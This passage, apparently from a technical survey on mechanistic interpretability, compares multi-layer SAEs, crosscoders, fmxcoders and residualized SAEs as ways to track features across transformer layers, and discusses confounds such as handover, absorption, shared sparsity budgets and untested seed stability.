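All of these controls involve comparing two dictionaries. An alternative is to train a single dictionary on every layer, so that latent 512 is the same latent throughout the model and the width can't differ between layers. Researchers have done this in two main ways, which use different definitions of "the same feature".

### One direction for every layer

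Lawson and colleagues trained a "multi-layer SAE", which uses the same weights for every layer. Each token's activation vector at each layer is a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. The SAE receives no information about which layer a vector came from. Most of the experiments used TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream and 32 active latents per vector.

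If features persist, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, Lawson and colleagues computed how each latent's activation divides among the layers. For latent $j$ on token $t$, the share at layer $\ell$ is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the latent's activation there. The variance of the layer number under this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly. The variance is 0 on each token but 9 when the two are pooled.

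Real latents behaved much like this. Over 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents. Its variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of its pooled variance. So most latents can fire at many layers, but on a given token they mostly fire at one.

This doesn't show that features rarely persist, because with only 32 active latents per vector, a latent can drop out when others overtake it, even if its feature stays the same. In line with this, activations pooled over many tokens were spread more evenly over the layers when $k$ was larger.

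Dictionary size also affects how widely latents appear to be spread across layers, but the direction of the effect depends on the measure. In wider dictionaries, the pooled variance was higher, but latents were active at fewer layers and their activations were less evenly spread across them. Variance depends on how far apart the layers are, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4. Splitting can also lower the count of active layers, because Lawson and colleagues counted a layer only if the latent fired there on at least 10,000 tokens. If a latent fires on 30,000 tokens at each of six layers and a wider dictionary splits it into four equal parts, each part fires on 7,500 tokens per layer, so none of the six layers counts as active for any part.

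A changing coordinate system could also stop a latent from firing at successive layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore first mapped every layer into a common basis using the "tuned lens", a learned affine map from each layer to the last one. The pooled variance fell to 37–41% of the total, while the single-token share rose. Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because the share is the single-token variance divided by the pooled variance. For example, if the pooled variance falls from 70 to 40 and the single-token variance stays at 3.5, the share rises from 5% to about 9%. Plots for a single prompt showed only a modest increase in spread. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it may not align individual features.

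The reconstructions provide better evidence for shared structure. On three Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained SAEs on single layers with the same settings. Each single-layer SAE reconstructed its own layer best, but the multi-layer SAE came close on that layer and was more consistent across the others. One dictionary could therefore reconstruct the layers roughly as well as several dictionaries of the same size, either because the layers share many directions or because the single-layer dictionaries had more latents than they needed.

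### When a feature turns

The multi-layer SAE has a built-in bias because each latent has only one direction for all layers. If the model rotates a feature by 90 degrees between layers A and B, no single latent can represent it at both, so one latent switches off and another switches on. This *handover* looks the same as the model dropping one feature and computing an unrelated one.

Smaller turns can have a similar effect. If a feature turns by 60 degrees between two layers, a single latent halfway between the two directions misses a quarter of the feature's squared length at both layers. Two latents, one for each direction, can remove this error. But at a layer in between, where the feature has turned by 30 degrees, both latents must fire at about 0.58 of the feature's strength. The feature then seems to split and merge as it moves through the model.

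Lawson and colleagues looked for groups of latents that represent the same feature at different layers by comparing the cosines between decoder directions with those in two sets of random vectors. One set contained several noisy copies of each vector, and its cosines had a clear second peak at around 0.5. The trained SAEs had only slightly more high cosines than the set of unrelated random vectors, so families of near-duplicates seem to be uncommon. But this test would miss a feature that moves from one latent to another when its direction turns by 90 degrees, because the two latents would have a cosine of 0.

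Firing patterns could reveal it, since the first latent's activation at layer A should correlate with the second's at layer B. But finding such pairs again requires matching latents across layers.

### One activation, with a direction for each layer

A crosscoder, which the section on shrinkage described for pairs of models, allows directions to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent one activation for the whole model and a separate decoder direction at each layer. For layer activations $a^\ell$,

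$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}} a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}} f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}.$$

With the penalty weight $\lambda$ written out, as in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_\ell \|d_j^\ell\|,$$

where $d_j^\ell$ is latent $j$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. The norms $\|d_j^\ell\|$ describe the latent's persistence, and the cosine between $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ measures its drift. Neither requires a matching rule.

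The multi-layer SAE matches features across layers by direction, so it has trouble when a feature's direction changes between layers. The crosscoder matches features by the tokens they fire on, so it has trouble when a feature fires on different tokens in different layers.

| Change between A and B | Multi-layer SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | One latent fires at both layers | One latent with the same direction at both |
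| The feature turns by 90 degrees | One latent fires at A, another at B | One latent whose directions have a cosine of 0 |
| The feature disappears on half its tokens | One latent fires less often at B | Two latents, or one with a shorter vector at B |
| The feature disappears completely | One latent fires only at A | One latent with no vector at B |

The third row shows a limit of decoder norms. If one latent covers all the tokens, minimising squared error makes its vector at B an average over them, which is half as long. The vector would also be half as long if the feature remained on every token at half strength, so the norm can't distinguish the two cases.

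The penalty also affects the norms. Lindsey and colleagues sum the norms over layers, so a latent with norm 1 at each of four layers is penalized four times as much as one with norm 1 at a single layer. They also describe an alternative, the square root of the summed squares, which would only double the penalty. That version penalizes a latent less for covering many layers, so the same features could appear to persist across more layers.

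In their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which implies that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed roughly twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most crosscoder latents had their largest norm at one layer and smaller norms in the layers before and after it, often declining gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even at layers where the norm remained high.

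This is the most direct published evidence of drift, but Lindsey and colleagues present it as preliminary, and it has at least two complications. One is that they normalised each layer separately, which makes a feature of constant size seem to weaken as the residual stream grows. Multiplying each norm by that layer's scale corrects for this, and is necessary before interpreting a decline as a loss.

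The other complication is that a decoder vector can include whatever else the model reliably adds on the same tokens. The latent's direction then seems to change between layers even though the original direction is still in the residual stream, as in the "panic" example from GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this in a crosscoder trained on the input and output of a feed-forward block. For latents with substantial decoder norms at both the input and the output, the two decoder directions were only weakly similar on average. They suggest that these blocks relay many features along a different axis, which might explain why decoder directions drift across layers.

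### What a latent reads and what it writes

Norms describe what a latent writes to each layer, but its encoder may take its information from only a few of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. For latent $j$ they compute

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_\ell S_j^\ell}{\max_\ell S_j^\ell},$$

which ranges from 1, for dependence on a single layer, to the number of layers. For *norm coherence*, $S_j^\ell$ is the decoder norm at layer $\ell$. For *functional coherence*, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when they set that layer's input to zero. In ordinary crosscoders on eight middle layers, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence only about 2.

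Demou and colleagues conclude that the norms are misleading and that crosscoders mostly fail to learn cross-layer features. The first conclusion is reasonable if someone uses the norms to decide where a latent gets its information, but the second doesn't follow from these numbers. If a feature is equally easy to read at all eight layers, an encoder needs to read only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a "weakly causal" crosscoder, in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Every latent in it would have a functional coherence of exactly 1, however long its feature persisted.

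Factorised masked crosscoders, or fmxcoders, combine two remedies, factorisation and masking. Factorisation builds the encoder and decoder weights from three smaller sets of numbers, one each for the stream's dimensions, the latents and the layers. Masking hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct that layer. This favours latents that can read the same information from other layers. Demou and colleagues found that functional coherence roughly doubled, but only when they combined the two.

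All versions had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The table shows the variance explained by fmxcoders with masking and the F1 score of their best single latent on six classification tasks.

| Model | Variance: SAE | Crosscoder | Fmxcoder | F1: SAE | Crosscoder | Fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.6% | 87.0% | 93.3% | 65.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 65.0 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
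| Pythia-1.4B | 97.8% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 64.6 | 47.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 78.1% | 86.1% | 64.8 | 51.2 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder used one set of active latents for eight middle layers and explained about as much variance as an SAE for a single layer. This is good evidence that these layers share most of their structure.

The comparison with ordinary crosscoders is harder to interpret. Multiplying out an fmxcoder's factors gives the weights of an ordinary crosscoder, so an ordinary one could in principle have done equally well. The factorisation also barely restricts individual latents. A count based on the published settings gives each GPT-2 latent 6,100 adjustable parameters to determine its 6,144 decoder weights. Yet without masking, fmxcoders had 25–50% lower squared error than ordinary crosscoders. The ordinary crosscoders had probably stopped at a poor solution, so their weak scores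 may reflect training difficulties as much as their design.

### Removing what carries over

Residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs, go in the opposite direction. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate dictionary for each selected layer but first remove what a linear prediction can explain. They fit an affine map from layer A to layer B and train B's SAE on the remainder

$$r^B = h^B - (M h^A + c).$$

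To reconstruct layer B, they apply the map to the reconstruction of A and add the SAE's output.

They tested this on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and on sets of four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 latents per layer. The affine maps explained much of the later layer's variance, but less as the layers got further apart. Much of what a later SAE would normally learn is therefore already linearly predictable from earlier layers.

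In Pythia, ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs did (78–86% compared with 82–90%). But when Poduval and colleagues replaced all selected layers of Gemma with reconstructions in a single run, ReSAEs raised the prediction loss by less (0.74–1.09 compared with 1.59–2.37). In Pythia, ReSAEs did better in this test only with at least 160 active latents per layer. ReSAEs were worse than ordinary SAEs at removing unwanted associations from a classifier, so their benefits depend on the task.

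Each ReSAE reconstruction builds on the previous ones, so the reconstruction at the fourth layer uses active latents from four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE at that layer uses only its own. The value of $k$ does not reflect these extra latents, which may account for some of the ReSAEs' improvement.

A ReSAE changes what a mismatch means when we track features across layers. A feature that persists should be mostly absent from the remainder at B, so B's dictionary should have no latent for it, and low match rates would be a sign of success. Calling a feature "new" means only that a linear map could not predict it. If the model always adds a vector $e$ when feature $d$ is present, the map may predict $e$ from $d$, and then no new latent appears.

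The map itself may be more useful for measuring drift. For a direction $d$ at layer A, $Md$ is its predicted contribution at layer B, so the cosine between $d$ and $Md$ estimates how much the direction turns between the layers, without a second dictionary. However, because one map has to fit all features, it will fit common ones better than rare ones that move differently.

### Splitting and absorption in a shared dictionary

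A single dictionary for all layers can't split a feature differently at each layer, but it can still split the feature. In the "evidence" example from the previous section, suppose the model can't distinguish legal evidence before layer 4. A crosscoder that reads all layers can have a latent that fires only on legal evidence. At layer 2, the latent's decoder vector would still reconstruct the general "evidence" direction, so its norm would make it look as if layer 2 already represents legal evidence.

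A latent for scientific evidence would have nearly the same decoder vector at layer 2, which would expose the mistake. The weakly causal design prevents the mistake, because a latent that reads layer 4 can't write to layer 2. But that design needed three to four times as many latents as an unrestricted crosscoder to reach the same performance.

Absorption can even create a false loss inside a multi-layer SAE. Let the parent feature $p$ have strength 1 at both layers, while the child $g$ grows from strength 0.2 at A to 1 at B. With the fully absorbed latents of the earlier toy example, the parent latent's activation is $1-r$ and the child latent's is $r$ when the child feature has strength $r$, so the output is

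$$(1-r)\,p + r\,(g+p) = p + r\,g.$$

Between the two layers, the model only strengthens the specific feature, and the reconstruction is perfect at both. But the parent latent's activation falls from 0.8 to 0, which makes it look as if the model dropped the general feature.

A crosscoder can't show this change, because each latent has the same activation at every layer. If it absorbs "starts with S" into "short", the parent latent doesn't activate on "short" at any layer. That removes a false difference between layers but could also hide a real one. If the model stopped representing the first letter at some layer, the evidence would be in the "short" latent's decoder.

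No published study seems to have measured absorption in a dictionary shared across layers. Poduval and colleagues list first-letter splitting and absorption among their evaluations but give no scores, and their dictionaries are not shared across layers. Lawson and colleagues used a rough proxy for splitting, the average cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. It was 0.275 in Pythia-70m and 0.180 in Pythia-1.4b. By a rough calculation, the same numbers of random directions would give about 0.18 and 0.10, so the latents have closer neighbours than chance would produce. The proxy doesn't distinguish between a split, a handover and features that really overlap. Applying the projection score from SAEBench to a multi-layer SAE would be more informative, since it could measure the same letter latents at every layer.

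### One budget for different layers

All layers must also share one sparsity setting. The multi-layer SAE allows 32 active latents per vector whether a layer has 30 active features or 150, so it has the same problem as separate SAEs with equal L0. It may also use more latents for some layers than for others. The share of latents active only at the first layer was larger in Llama 3.2 3B than in the other models.

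A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents can favour features shared across layers. A feature of size 1 at eight layers accounts for a total squared length of 8, while a feature of size 2 at one layer accounts for 4. If only one can be represented, the shared feature reduces the loss more, although it is half as strong at any one layer. The L1 penalty above doesn't create this preference, because it penalises the norm at each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates sparsity dynamically across layers, but in transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) adds a learned router that weights the layers before a shared TopK SAE, so a latent's apparent layer also depends on the router.

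Layers with large norms can also dominate the shared loss. Demou and colleagues average plain squared errors over layers. If the norm grew by 4.5% per layer and relative error were equal across layers, the last of their eight layers would contribute about 1.85 times as much to the loss as the first. Lawson and colleagues corrected their main loss for this, but not the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In their largest dictionaries, reconstruction of the last layer got worse, which they attribute to that layer's scale.

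Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling can also make shared features look specific to one layer in an L1 crosscoder. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents specific to one of two models tended to fire often and mix several meanings. Layer-specific latents may have the same problem. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares languages and time periods, trains a null crosscoder as a control. It accepts the real crosscoder's distinctions only if the real one has at least twice as many specific latents as the null. A simple null for layers would be a crosscoder trained on the same layer twice. Any latent specific to one copy would be an artifact, although this test can't detect shrinkage that depends on a feature being weaker at one layer.

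### Missing seed tests

A shared dictionary still depends on its random start. Lindsey and colleagues say that randomness in SAE training makes it hard to group similar latents afterwards, and that a crosscoder groups them during training. But a crosscoder trained with another seed might group them differently. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Lawson and colleagues report a comparison between seeds, and Demou and colleagues trained each main version only once.

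The closest measurements come from single-layer dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders trained with different seeds at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 were stable across seeds. We can't infer the rate for crosscoders from this, because they have to fit several layers at once and might be more or less constrained.

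The reappearance probability that Gerasimov and colleagues used for ordinary SAEs would work for crosscoders if researchers also compared, across seeds, each reappearing latent's decoder norms and the cosines between its decoder vectors at different layers. A feature could reappear with a different seed but start at a different layer or rotate by a different amount.
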